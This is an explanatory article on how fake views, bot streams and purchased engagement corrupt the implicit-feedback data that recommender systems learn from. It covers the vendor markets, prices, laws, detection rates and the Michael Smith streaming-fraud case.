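# Fake engagement, view buying and bot traffic as corruption of implicit feedback

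## What fake engagement is and how it becomes training data

Fake engagement is activity on an online platform (a view, like, follow, play or comment) that does not come from a person's own interest in the item. People buy it to look popular, to collect advertising money or royalties, to move a song up a chart, or to make a political message seem widely shared.

Platforms show this activity to the public as counts and also use it to train recommender systems, the software that chooses what each person sees or hears next. YouTube, TikTok and Spotify all run such systems, which learn largely from users' past behavior. A fabricated view can enter the training data as evidence that somebody liked the video.

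### Implicit feedback

A platform can ask users for explicit feedback on what they like, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up, but most users seldom give any. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as a view, a click or the time spent watching, that the platform records and treats as evidence of preference.

A model for television from 2008 shows how the reading works. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, write $r_{ui}$ for the number of times user $u$ watched show $i$ in full, so that 0.7 means 70 per cent of the show and 2 means two complete viewings. They turn this one number into two. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if the user watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. The confidence is $c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha r_{ui}$, and $\alpha = 40$ gave good results. The model then looks for a list of numbers $x_u$ for each user and $y_i$ for each show that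 minimise

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui} - x_u^{\top} y_i)^2$$

plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. One full viewing has weight 41, and a show the user never opened has weight 1. Two viewings have weight 81. Hu and colleagues let repeats add confidence because a single viewing can have many causes besides taste, while a habit is likelier to reflect an opinion. For a household that is reasonable. A script that plays one item all night earns an enormous weight by the same arithmetic.

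Short-video feeds now play the next clip automatically, so a click means little. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) gives this as a reason to predict watch time instead, which is available for every clip shown, whereas likes and comments are sparse. In *Beyond a Scalar*, Liu (2026) calls watch time the primary engagement signal in such feeds. A behavioural label is a logged action that engineers train a model to predict, such as "watched to the end".

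Labels inferred from viewing are unreliable even when the viewing is genuine. Hu and colleagues point out that a television may be on while the viewer sleeps. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) examined 7,601 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou who had each flagged at least one video as unwanted. They found that the watch fraction, viewing time divided by the video's length, had the same distribution for flagged videos as for the rest. Users sometimes watched a video to the end and then asked not to see it again. Over 95 per cent of these users flagged at most one video in a hundred, so the explicit feedback that could correct the inferred labels is nearly absent.

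### One view, several records

Suppose a viewer taps a ten-minute video on YouTube and leaves after seven minutes. The player reports the playback, and the log gains an entry that amounts to (user, video, time, 0.7).

YouTube then has to decide whether to accept the activity. According to YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted*, this takes time, and the company may slow, freeze or change a count while it checks that the activity came from humans, not programs. YouTube also audits old views periodically and removes fraudulent ones as new evidence appears. Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) found in *Doing data science with platforms crumbs* that these removals often happen long after most real viewers have watched the video.

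Since 24 August 2026, YouTube's public counter has counted a view from the first frame, even when a video starts playing only because someone's cursor rests on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). YouTube now calls a view that meets the older standard, a click or some seconds of watching, an "engaged view". The tap in the example counts as both a view and an engaged view.

Payment uses different definitions and a different schedule. An advertiser with a skippable ad longer than 30 seconds pays when someone watches at least 30 seconds or interacts with it. Google adjusts a creator's estimated earnings for invalid clicks and impressions at the end of the month. Under the rules in YouTube's *Invalid traffic on your videos*, the company can delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates, and can recover past payments by deducting them from later earnings.

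The training example is another record. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes a model that YouTube uses in production to pick candidate videos from a corpus of billions. For each past view, its training data include a code for the video, the channel name, the watch ratio, the watch time and the hours since the view. The model learns to predict the code of a video that the user clicked, and engineers choose which clicks to train on using a handcrafted reward for each one. The seven-minute view can therefore affect training in several ways. It may supply the code that the model must predict, or it may be part of the history from which the model predicts another video. The YouTube ranking models in *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) take watch history as input too. The view may also shape the video's code, because *PLUM* trains the codes so that videos which often occur together in people's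 viewing receive similar ones.

The public view count, the creator's pay and the training example all come from one playback, but one can change without affecting the others. The clearest evidence is from August 2026, when YouTube redefined the public view overnight without changing recommendations or the basis of creators' pay. A year earlier, an accident lowered the view count alone, though people were still watching. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (Geerling, 2025) reported that counted views on a technology channel fell by 40 to 50 per cent in a month while advertising revenue, likes and comments held steady. Geerling was nearly certain that the cause was a popular ad-blocking list, which had begun to block an address where the player sends viewing statistics. Desktop views recovered by 19 September, when the lists had apparently dropped the rule.

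Music streaming works similarly. Spotify's *Artificial streaming* lists three consequences for a stream that the company judges artificial. The stream earns no royalties, does not count toward public numbers or charts, and does not positively influence recommendations. Spotify (2025) warns artists that the spike may still be visible in their private statistics. YouTube's fake engagement policy states that artificial traffic "will not be counted" but makes no promise about training data. Outsiders cannot tell from a corrected counter whether the corresponding examples have been removed from the training set.

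### The assumption, and who breaks it

A recommender that learns from such records relies on the assumption that each one comes from one person acting on their own interest. The account must belong to a real person who doesn't also control many others, and that person's interest in the item must have led to the action. The sleeping television viewer violates the last condition by accident, while someone who sells views violates it deliberately, on items that customers choose.

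A *bot account* is an account that software operates. A *click farm* is an operation in which paid people or racks of phones produce engagement to order. A *Sybil account* is one of many accounts that a single party runs, through software or by hand, while pretending that they belong to separate people. A *purchased view* is a view that somebody paid a third party to deliver by any of these means, so it may come from software or a person.

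| Who acts | Is there a separate person behind the account? | Did interest in the item cause the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Software on accounts made for the job | No | No |
| Paid workers | Sometimes; one worker may run many accounts | No, the fee did |
| Software on a hijacked account | Yes, but the owner is not acting | No |
| A user who does not know that a video is playing | Yes | No |

Hijacked accounts matter more than their place in the table suggests, because their earlier history is genuine. A fake view from one links the promoted video to a real person's tastes, which gives the model strong statistical evidence for recommending the video to people with similar histories. A new bot account has no such history. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2016), a study of fake comments on YouTube by researchers at Google and Cornell, lists malware alongside fake accounts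 among the methods that Google had seen.

Which record a buyer needs to corrupt depends on the buyer's goal. A musician who wants to look successful needs to inflate only the public counter. Someone committing royalty fraud needs fake plays to enter the payment record. *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members*, from the European association of independent music companies IMPALA, cites the American case of Michael Smith as an example of how AI can supply both the bots and the tracks they play. To affect ranking, fake plays have to be counted by the chart or the recommender. Musicology Now's *Not Like Us* recounts that the rapper Drake alleged in a November 2024 legal filing that Universal Music Group and Spotify had used bots to raise a rival's song. Political buyers would gain from corrupting both the counter and the recommender, which is why Castaldo and colleagues chose to study French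 news and politics channels. If a platform removes fake plays only from the counter, the musician loses what they bought, but the fake plays may remain in the payment and ranking data.

### What the platforms forbid

YouTube's *Fake engagement policy* bans anything that artificially increases views, likes, comments or other metrics, whether through automatic systems or by "serving up videos to unsuspecting viewers". YouTube considers engagement legitimate when "a human user's primary intent is to authentically interact with the content", and illegitimate when it results from coercion or deception, or when its sole purpose is financial gain.

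Spotify uses a similar test, "genuine user listening intent". YouTube's rules on invalid traffic are broader: they cover even unintentional boosts to advertising revenue and apply whether or not the creator had any part in the traffic. Terms vary even within one company. In YouTube's *Spam Policy*, bots and rewards for likes come under "engagement manipulation", while "fake engagement" means pestering an audience with polls like "click the heart if you like food". Real people answer these polls, and their clicks may well reflect what they like, so the clicks are not fake engagement in the sense used here.

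It is sensible to define fake engagement by intent, but such a rule is hard to enforce because logs don't record intent. Li and colleagues also start from the idea that fake engagement does not reflect genuine interest, but they search for lockstep behaviour, meaning accounts that act on the same videos at nearly the same times more often than chance would explain. An intent-based rule and a pattern-based detector will both classify activity from a rack of phones as fake, but they can give different results for activity by people.

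### Hard cases

In each of the following cases, the person, the label, or both may be false. The person is false if no separate human being is acting through the account, and the label is false if the action does not reflect the preference that a model will infer from it.

Creators can buy views through YouTube's own advertising by paying to promote a video, and YouTube assures them that its Promotions tab does not increase the risk of invalid traffic. The viewers are real but may have no interest in the video, since YouTube's public view count includes plays of ads that viewers cannot skip. If a model were trained on such a play as "watched to the end", the label would be false even though nobody had committed fraud. The platform knows that an ad caused the play and can discount it in training, whereas a click farm's views are valuable only as long as the platform doesn't know what caused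 them.

Some fans replay a song to lift it in a chart. They are real people who like the song, so a positive label is correct, but its weight is too large. The formula of Hu and colleagues gives one play a weight of 41 and 200 plays a weight of 8,001, most of which reflects the fan's devotion to the chart. (They also tried a logarithmic version, in which each further replay adds less.) YouTube treats the same video running on several devices or in several tabs as low-quality playbacks, which it may discard. Spotify, according to Soundshock Audio's *Spotify urges artists to dissuade fans from inorganic streaming*, wants artists to discourage fans from artificial streaming, and its guidance addresses looping directly. A fan who loops a song and listens to it still meets Spotify's test of listening intent, but streams from a muted phone left running overnight do not.

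In exchange groups, creators subscribe to one another's channels. Every member is a real, separate person, and often no money changes hands, so the clause about financial gain does not cover them. Each subscription is still a false label, because it is given in return for another. YouTube allows creators to ask for subscribers but bans offers to subscribe "only if" the other side does the same. This distinction is right because a condition replaces the viewer's own interest as the reason to subscribe, which a simple request does not.

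Suppose someone is paid a few cents to open a cooking video, enjoys it, and stays for twenty minutes after the paid minute ends. The click was not evidence of preference, but the watch fraction mostly is. Under YouTube's wording, the engagement is illegitimate at first, because its sole purpose is money, and stops being so at some unrecorded moment. Whether engagement is fake depends on what caused it, while whether a label is accurate depends on what the person likes. Fake engagement can therefore produce a correct label, as this viewer's click does. Genuine engagement can also produce a wrong one, as when the Kuaishou user watches an unwanted video to the end. The paid click is still unreliable training data, because the payment would have produced it whether or not the viewer liked cooking.

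Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find out how to fix a bicycle brake, and the agent opens four repair videos from its owner's account. On a literal reading, these views fail YouTube's rules, because its written test requires a human user and its counting rules are meant to exclude computer programs. But one real person is behind the account, and the agent visited because of that person's interest in brakes, so the choice of topic is decent evidence about the owner. The fraction of each video watched is useless as evidence, because an agent that plays a video to the end has not enjoyed it, and one that leaves after two seconds may have found exactly what the owner needed. To preserve the evidence of interest without training on misleading watch times, a platform would have to keep the topic and drop the watch time, which it can do only if the agent identifies itself as software.

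## How fake views and accounts are produced and sold

People who buy fake views usually get them from a reseller rather than the producer. One business supplies the phone numbers needed to register accounts, and another runs the accounts with software or paid workers. Wholesale websites list what the operators can deliver, and retail shops resell it to the public. The largest vendors do several of these jobs themselves.

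### Phone numbers

To open an account on most platforms, a person must enter a code that the platform texts to a phone number. Vendors get around this check with SIM farms, devices that hold many SIM cards and can receive codes in bulk for customers. Some vendors also route customers' web traffic through mobile networks to hide its origin.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025), a paper in *Science*, analyses a year of these vendors' prices. The data come from the team's public tracker, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 platforms in every country. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the team identified seventeen vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The same article says that the index is calculated from four of those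 ten at a time. Each price is for one text-message verification, which is only the first cost of running a fake account.

Between July 2024 and July 2025, verifying an account by phone cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Japan's high prices do little to protect Japanese users of Facebook or Instagram, though, because a buyer can register an account in a country where verification is cheap and use it anywhere.

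Messaging apps are different because other users can see an account's phone number, which shows its country. Someone who wants to influence an election through WhatsApp or Telegram therefore needs local numbers. The Cambridge team studied eight platforms and found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 15 per cent for WhatsApp and 12 per cent for Telegram. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. This fits their explanation that influence operations were buying accounts, but prices alone aren't enough to identify the buyers.

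The cheapest phone numbers often fail to verify an account. When researchers tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. If a provider charges for failed attempts, the lower rate means each verified account costs nearly five times the price of one attempt. Much of the difference comes from the type of SIM. Companies sell virtual numbers by the thousand for business use, but these often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms block them. A physical SIM from an ordinary mobile operator is much harder to tell from a consumer's.

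Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes a network that rented out phone numbers from over 80 countries. The network and its customers used the numbers to set up close to 50 million fake accounts. In a 2025 operation, police arrested seven people and seized 1,200 SIM devices and 40,000 SIM cards. That is roughly 1,200 accounts per seized card, although the network had probably used up other cards before the raid. A high ratio is plausible because one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Anton Dek, a lead author of the *Science* paper, explains that vendors recover the cost of a card by selling verifications for popular apps such as Facebook, then profit from selling verifications for the rest.

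### From accounts to views

Buyers can also purchase ready-made accounts instead of registering new ones. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) explains that scammers do this because an account with an existing audience looks legitimate, saves them the work of finding followers, and helps them evade detection. *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026), from the security company DomainTools, reports that the reseller markets have expanded since December 2024. A bought account with a genuine history can mislead a recommender in the same way as a hijacked one.

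Some sellers own large numbers of fake accounts. Devumi, an American company that closed in 2018, had an estimated stock of at least 3.5 million automated accounts, according to Paul, Weiss' *Social Media Bot Company Devumi LLC Reaches $2.5 Million Settlement with FTC* (2019). Thousands of them used real people's personal details.

Fake engagement comes from both bots and paid workers. In *Paying for Likes* (2014), researchers set up Facebook pages as bait, bought likes for them and studied the accounts that delivered the likes. Some suppliers used disposable bot accounts, which had few connections to one another and delivered likes in bursts. Others delivered likes slowly from well-connected accounts that were either real or convincing imitations. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) describes workers hired through websites for small paid tasks to like, vote and follow. Some also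 create accounts and give the passwords to the client.

Views and plays are especially easy to automate. Nevado-Catalán, Pastrana and colleagues (2022) point out in *An analysis of fake social media engagement services* that one account can play the same track many times, and that some music platforms don't require an account. They name botnets, networks of hijacked devices controlled by one operator, as the main source of fake engagement. Phone farms are a more expensive alternative in which each handset has its own SIM and can run the platform's real app.

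### Wholesale panels

People in the trade call their product "social media marketing", or SMM, and the wholesale websites are known as SMM panels. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues collected the price lists of 58 English-language panels every day from March to August 2020. They found 294 kinds of service for 59 platforms, which the sellers had split into about 61,000 variants. Ninety-eight per cent of the panels sold YouTube views.

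Much of this apparent variety comes from resale. Panels copy one another's listings, including the spelling mistakes, and change only the price. Some also sell ready-made panels with hosting, a website and a software connection for passing on orders. The number of panels is therefore a poor measure of the number of independent producers.

The listings also show how sellers adapt to detection. "Drip" means that the engagement arrives gradually, which looks more like natural growth. "Drop" is the share that disappears after delivery, usually because the platform removes it. "Refill" is a promise to replace what disappears, normally for a few weeks or months. Buyers can choose a country for 44 per cent of the YouTube view services and 58 per cent of the Spotify play services. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues bought nothing, so they could not tell which of these labels described a real difference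 and which were advertising. (Researchers at a NATO-accredited centre did make purchases, for Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*.)

A refill promise applies to the public counter because that is all a buyer can check. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to produce views that remain on the counter, and buyers cannot verify any effect on the recommender.

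### Retail shops

Finding a retail shop takes no special knowledge. For the 2026 conference paper *Accountability Gaps in the Fake Follower Market*, Kalameyets, Owens and colleagues from Newcastle and Luxembourg scanned 30,000 search results across 24 countries and identified more than 2,000 services selling fake activity. The same shops tended to appear in countries with similar languages and cultures. Many of the shops accept payment through mainstream processors. According to the University of Cambridge, vendors of phone verifications often use Russian or Chinese payment systems instead. Western banks and card companies could therefore put more pressure on the shops than on their suppliers.

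In *Fake Likes, Real Risks*, Sergeeva (2025) presented a study of 881 webshops selling fake engagement to the EU market, together with interviews with 15 social media marketing experts. It found major gaps between what the shops promise and what they deliver. Campus Halensis' *The industry of bought likes and followers* reports on about 30 interviews by German researchers, who found that the shop owners were almost always men aged 30 or under. The owners did not regard the work as fraud and saw it as a step towards a recognised job in online marketing.

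The most recent retail prices come from Surfshark's *Fake engagement* (2026), published in August. A thousand views cost $1.40 on TikTok and $6.70 on YouTube, and a thousand random positive comments cost $140 on TikTok and $93 on YouTube. Surfshark took these prices from only two shops, SocialWick and BuzzVoice. It also sells security software, so it benefits when people worry about online deception, but the prices are advertised and anyone can check them.

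| 1,000 units on YouTube | Wholesale median, 2020 (Nevado-Catalán and colleagues) | Retail, 2026 (Surfshark) |
|---|---|---|
| Views | $2.10 | $6.70 |
| Shares | $1.89 | $17 |
| Subscribers | $16.52 | $78 |
| Comments | $42 | $93 |

The two columns differ in both year and level of the market, so the gap between them reflects more than the shops' markup. Prices also vary widely between sellers. The middle half of the wholesale offers for Instagram comments ran from $8.76 to $60 per thousand. Nevado-Catalán and colleagues took such disparities as a sign of an undeveloped market, in which sellers didn't know what their services were worth. Kalameyets and colleagues still found substantial price dispersion in 2026, which weakens that explanation. More likely, buyers can't judge quality before they pay, so a shop can charge more for the same views.

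### Why views are cheap and comments dear

Unlike a comment, a view may not need an account or any text. A program can also produce views repeatedly from one account, whereas anyone scrolling down would notice hundreds of comments from the same account under a video.

Verifying a TikTok account costs $0.11 on average, according to the Cambridge index. A seller charging $1.40 per thousand views recovers that after about 80 views, ignoring other expenses. On Instagram, verification averages $0.10, so verifying a thousand new accounts would cost about $100, yet the shops sell a thousand followers for no more than $20. Unless the seller has a much cheaper source of accounts, each account must serve at least five buyers to cover that cost. The same accounts would then turn up for one customer after another, which is one reason to expect the lockstep behaviour that Li and colleagues searched for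 on YouTube.

Nevado-Catalán and colleagues found that comments tailored to a post cost several times as much as generic ones, and suggested that human work was the reason. They also asked whether automatic text generation would remove that cost. Language models can now write a plausible comment for almost nothing, but comments were still the most expensive product in Surfshark's survey. Surfshark priced random comments, which need no tailoring, so the remaining cost probably comes from the accounts and how quickly platforms remove them.

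On TikTok, $140 buys either 1,000 comments or 100,000 views. This is a problem for a recommender that learns mostly from views, because they are much cheaper to fake than comments. Surfshark concludes that the number of comments may be a better sign of authenticity than the number of views, though not a reliable one by itself.

However, the cost of misleading a model depends on more than the price per unit. A popular video has far more genuine views than genuine comments, so a thousand fake comments can increase its comment count by a much larger percentage than a thousand fake views increase its view count. A view that ends as soon as it is counted is also weak evidence for a model that predicts whether people watch to the end. Faking a complete viewing of a ten-minute video occupies a device or a worker for longer, so it should cost more, and the advertised price of "views" may understate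 the cost of corrupting a watch-time label.

### The law as a cost to sellers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed its first complaint against a seller of fake engagement in 2019, against Devumi. It alleged that Devumi had filled more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers and made over 32,000 sales of YouTube views, some of them to musicians who wanted their songs to look popular. The FTC argued that the company gave customers the means to deceive other people. On that theory, the harm was to anyone who believed the inflated counts, and the complaint did not depend on damage to recommendations.

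The FTC settlement banned Devumi's owner, German Calas, from the trade and imposed a judgment of $2.5 million, the amount he had allegedly received from the business. But the FTC agreed to suspend the rest once he paid $250,000. Devumi had also settled with the attorneys general of New York and Florida earlier that year, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert (2019). Search Engine Journal's *Selling likes and followers has been ruled illegal by the FTC* puts the New York settlement at $50,000 and cites a *New York Times* estimate that Devumi had taken in about $15 million. The FTC and New York payments together equal 2 per cent of that estimate. Losing the business, which closed after the newspaper exposed it, must have cost Calas far more.

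A rule adopted in 2024 gives the FTC stronger enforcement powers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Misuse of fake indicators of social media influence* (2024) prohibits selling fake indicators that the seller "knew or should have known to be fake" if people can use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. BCLP's *What the FTC’s Final Rule Means for Fake Indicators* lists views, plays, likes, followers and comments among the indicators covered. Buyers are also liable, but only if their own purpose is commercial. Someone who buys views for a purely political video may therefore not be liable, but the seller still is, because another customer could use the same product commercially.

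Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Benesch. If a court had counted each of Devumi's 32,000 sales of YouTube views as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum would have been about $1.7 billion. These penalties matter only if the FTC uses them against sellers. At the end of 2025 it sent warning letters to nearly a dozen companies, but the letters mainly concerned reviews and testimonials.

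The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits buying fake likes and followers, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Dutch consumer regulator ACM has acted against both the businesses that sell them and the people who buy them. ACM's *Influencers stop using fake likes and fake followers* reports that six influencers stopped using fake likes and followers after ACM confronted them, and that ACM warned tens of thousands of buyers in early 2022. Kalameyets and colleagues conclude that legal obligations in this market remain unclear. They argue that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms and search engines, could resolve this but lacks the necessary guidance.

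Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The University of Cambridge dated the law to April 2025, when the government had only announced it. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, reported on 3 November that the ban was in force and covers devices that can use five or more SIM cards. Ministers justified the ban as a measure against fraudulent texts, and the eight arrests Jackson reported concern stolen card details, but the same equipment is also used to verify fake accounts.

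It is too early to know whether the ban has raised the price of British verifications, and the *Science* data end more than a year before it took effect. After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers by September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. A British ban could likewise make it harder to pose as a British user on WhatsApp while leaving the cost of a fake YouTube view almost unchanged.

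## How much recorded engagement is fake

Nobody knows what share of recorded engagement is fake, because a platform can count only the fakes it catches. Suppose a music service marks 2 per cent of its plays as fraudulent. If its detector finds half of the fraud, the true share is 4 per cent, and if it finds a tenth, the true share is 20 per cent. The service cannot tell from its detections alone which figure is right, because a missed fake looks like any other play in the log. Detectors also flag some real listeners, which inflates the measured share.

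### Accounts and plays

Published estimates use different units, and a small share of accounts can produce a large share of activity. For example, if 10 of 1,000 accounts are bots and the 990 real listeners each play 20 songs a day, the listeners produce 19,800 plays. If each bot plays 495 songs a day, the bots add 4,950, so 1 per cent of the accounts produce 20 per cent of the plays.

Music services generally count a play after 30 seconds, so 495 plays need take only a little over four hours. In general, if a fraction $f$ of accounts is fake and each fake account is $k$ times as active as a real one, the fake share of plays is

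$$\frac{fk}{fk + 1 - f}$$

In the example, $k$ is 24.75. A bot that ran all day and skipped every song at 30 seconds would make 2,880 plays. If 1 per cent of accounts did this, they would produce 59 per cent of all plays. Fake accounts can also make up a larger share of accounts than of likes, since a vendor who uses each account for one like a month may hold many accounts and produce few likes.

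A platform's estimate of its fake accounts is a poor measure of how badly its training data are corrupted, because a model trained on plays is affected by the share of plays that are fake, not the share of accounts.

### What the music services detect

Music streaming is the best-measured case, partly because the fraud has obvious victims. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that services pay royalties from a limited pool of revenue, so money paid for fake plays comes out of other musicians' earnings. At the French parliament's request, the culture minister asked the Centre national de la musique (CNM), the country's public body for music, to investigate. CNM's *Stream manipulation* (2023) uses data from three services on all their streams played in France in 2021. YouTube, Apple Music and Amazon Music could not or would not provide the data CNM requested.

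| Service | Detected fakes, share of all streams | Detected fakes, share of streams of the top 10 tracks | What the detector judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 1.14% | 0.25% | Tracks, EPs and albums |
| Qobuz | 1.6% | 13.3% | Periods of abnormal activity by one user |
| Deezer | 2.6% | 0.65% | Users; Deezer removes all of a flagged user's streams for that day |

Deezer did not necessarily have twice as much fraud as Spotify, because its method also counts any genuine listening that a flagged user did on the same day. CNM warns that user-level detection produces some false positives, and says that nobody should add or compare the three figures because each service used its own method. Its summary nevertheless gives a total of 1 to 3 billion fraudulent streams, apparently by applying the 1 to 3 per cent range to the whole French market, including the services that supplied no data.

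Rates of fake streaming varied widely within each catalogue. On Spotify and Deezer, more than 80 per cent of the detected fakes were on tracks outside the 10,000 most played. On Qobuz, by contrast, rates were highest at the top of the chart, perhaps because a smaller audience makes a chart easier to manipulate. Rates also differed by genre in distributors' records of their tracks on Deezer, where 22.5 per cent of ambient streams were fake, compared with 1.1 per cent of hip-hop streams.

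The rate of fake streams on Deezer also varied with how music reached the service. Five large companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, distributed the tracks behind 75 per cent of all streams but less than 45 per cent of detected fakes. About 1.5 per cent of their streams were detected as fake, which implies a rate near 6 per cent for the remaining quarter of streams.

More recent figures vary even more widely. Deezer puts fraud at 8 per cent of all its streams in 2025. Apple Music identified as many as 2 billion fraudulent streams that year, which RouteNote (2026) reports as less than 0.5 per cent of listening. In an older comparison, Radio X puts Spotify below 1 per cent, but notes that services may define fraud differently and that only some have a free tier. Apple's head of music, Oliver Schusser, calls the company's fines "a very effective tool" in an interview quoted by 9to5Mac.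 A low rate of detected fraud could result from either effective deterrence or poor detection.

The rise at Deezer from 2.6 to 8 per cent does not show that fraud tripled, because the earlier figure covers only France and detection has changed since. CNM recorded that a new algorithm introduced in early 2022 had significantly increased the amount of fraud one company caught. Repeating the French study with a consistent method would help. In *Fake streams, real phenomenon* (2023), CNM promised a new study for 2024, but in July 2026 the Sénat's *Le Centre national de la musique en mode majeur* still listed streaming fraud among the subjects needing new studies.

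### Plays of AI-generated tracks

The figure that gets the most attention comes from Deezer, which reports that up to 85 per cent of plays of AI-generated music are fraudulent. It covers only tracks that Deezer's software identifies as fully AI-generated. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), such tracks made up more than half of new uploads at their peak in June 2026 but only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. The 85 per cent is also a maximum. Deezer (2026) said in January that the share varied "depending on the month", and it has not published an average for the year.

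Even if AI tracks had 3 per cent of streams all year and 85 per cent of those were fake, those fake plays would make up about 2.6 per cent of all streams. Fraud across the catalogue was 8 per cent of streams, so at least two-thirds of the fake plays were on tracks that Deezer had not identified as AI-generated. Removing every AI track from the training data would therefore leave most of the detected fraud in place.

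Deezer's own policy raises the fake share of plays on AI tracks. Since 2025 it has kept these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, which removes much of their genuine audience. Its researchers did this partly to find out how many people would seek the music out unprompted, according to Michigan Public (2025), which put the fraudulent share at about 70 per cent at the time. If 85 of every 100 plays are fake and recommendations quadrupled the real plays from 15 to 60, the fake share would fall to 59 per cent with the same number of fake plays. The 85 per cent figure therefore can't be applied to a service that recommends AI music.

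Deezer has a commercial interest here because it licenses its AI detector to other companies. It has also acted on its findings, announcing in July that it would shrink its catalogue by taking down AI tracks used for fraud, along with any that nobody had played for six months.

### Michael Smith

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected more than $8 million in royalties for plays by bots. His case shows why so much fraud is found far from the top of the charts. Prosecutors said a streaming service would notice an abnormal number of plays of one song, so Smith used AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs (The Washington Times, 2026).

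He ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time, as Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports. In one month of 2023 they produced 80.9 million streams, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). On one song, that would be 2.7 million plays a day, enough to put an unknown musician among the world's biggest hits. The picture changes if the plays are spread evenly over 200,000 tracks, a low reading of "hundreds of thousands":

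- Each track gets about 405 plays a month, or 13 a day, and Smith divided these among Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music.
- Each account, if all 10,000 were running, makes about 270 plays a day, which takes nine hours with two-minute songs.
- A given account plays a given track about once in two years.

When fake plays are spread across a huge catalogue, no track is popular enough to attract attention, and no account seems devoted to any one track. A detector that looks for sudden spikes in a song's plays would find nothing. The accounts are less well hidden, because they still play far more music than most people do. Spreading the plays also doesn't hide the fact that the catalogue has almost no listeners outside one group of accounts.

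Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) recounts that a distributor flagged Smith's streams in March 2018 and warned him that October that it would pull his releases. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy", and the royalties continued for six more years. During that time, the services that paid him were counting many of his bots' plays as genuine listening, so any fraud estimate based on their detections would have been too low.

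Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. On 6 October a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) describes the case as the department's first criminal charge for AI-assisted streaming fraud.

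### Penalties for artificial streams

Spotify now fines companies that deliver tracks it classifies as artificial. A track qualifies if Spotify judges more than 90 per cent of its streams in a month to be fake, according to DigDis' *Artificial streaming on Spotify*. The distributor FUGA says the fine is a flat €10 per track per month. TuneCore, another distributor, says the charge began in April 2024 and passes it on to the account holder. Spotify may also drop the track from its playlists, or remove it altogether if it appears to exist mainly for artificial streaming.

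The 90 per cent threshold protects musicians from a fine when somebody else sends a modest number of bots to their songs. It also means a count of fined tracks would be a poor guide to how common fake plays are. A song with 1,000 real plays and 8,000 fake ones, for example, is 89 per cent artificial but incurs no fine.

A flat fee of €10 per track is hardest on someone who spreads plays thinly across many tracks, and trivial for a musician who buys a million plays of one single. Smith's $8 million came from billions of plays, so he earned at most 0.4 cents for each, and a track with 405 plays a month would have brought in about $1.60. If Spotify had caught that track, the fee would have been several times its monthly earnings on all four services together.

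Apple's fine grows with the size of the fraud. 9to5Mac reports that Apple doubled it in 2026, to between 10 and 50 per cent of the royalties the fake plays would have earned, and that Apple also withholds those royalties. Before running costs, a fraudster still profits at the top rate unless Apple catches at least two-thirds of the fake plays. The deterrent effect of both penalties therefore depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows.

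### What Meta, TikTok and YouTube count

The large social platforms publish how much they remove, usually without a total to compare it with. Meta is a partial exception. In its enforcement report for the first quarter of 2019, it said it had disabled 2.2 billion fake Facebook accounts, almost as many as the 2.4 billion accounts in use each month. Yet Meta estimated that only about 5 per cent of the accounts in use, or some 120 million, were fake. The figures are compatible because Meta had blocked most of the 2.2 billion within minutes of registration. If one operator's script tries to register a thousand times, the removal count rises by a thousand, but the number of accounts in use may not change.

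In the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported removing about 1 billion fake accounts and estimated that 3 per cent of accounts were fake. The estimate is more useful because it comes from reviewing a sample of accounts and measures fakes as a share of the total. But reviewers can mistake a convincing fake for a person, and the share of accounts that are fake doesn't show how many likes they produced.

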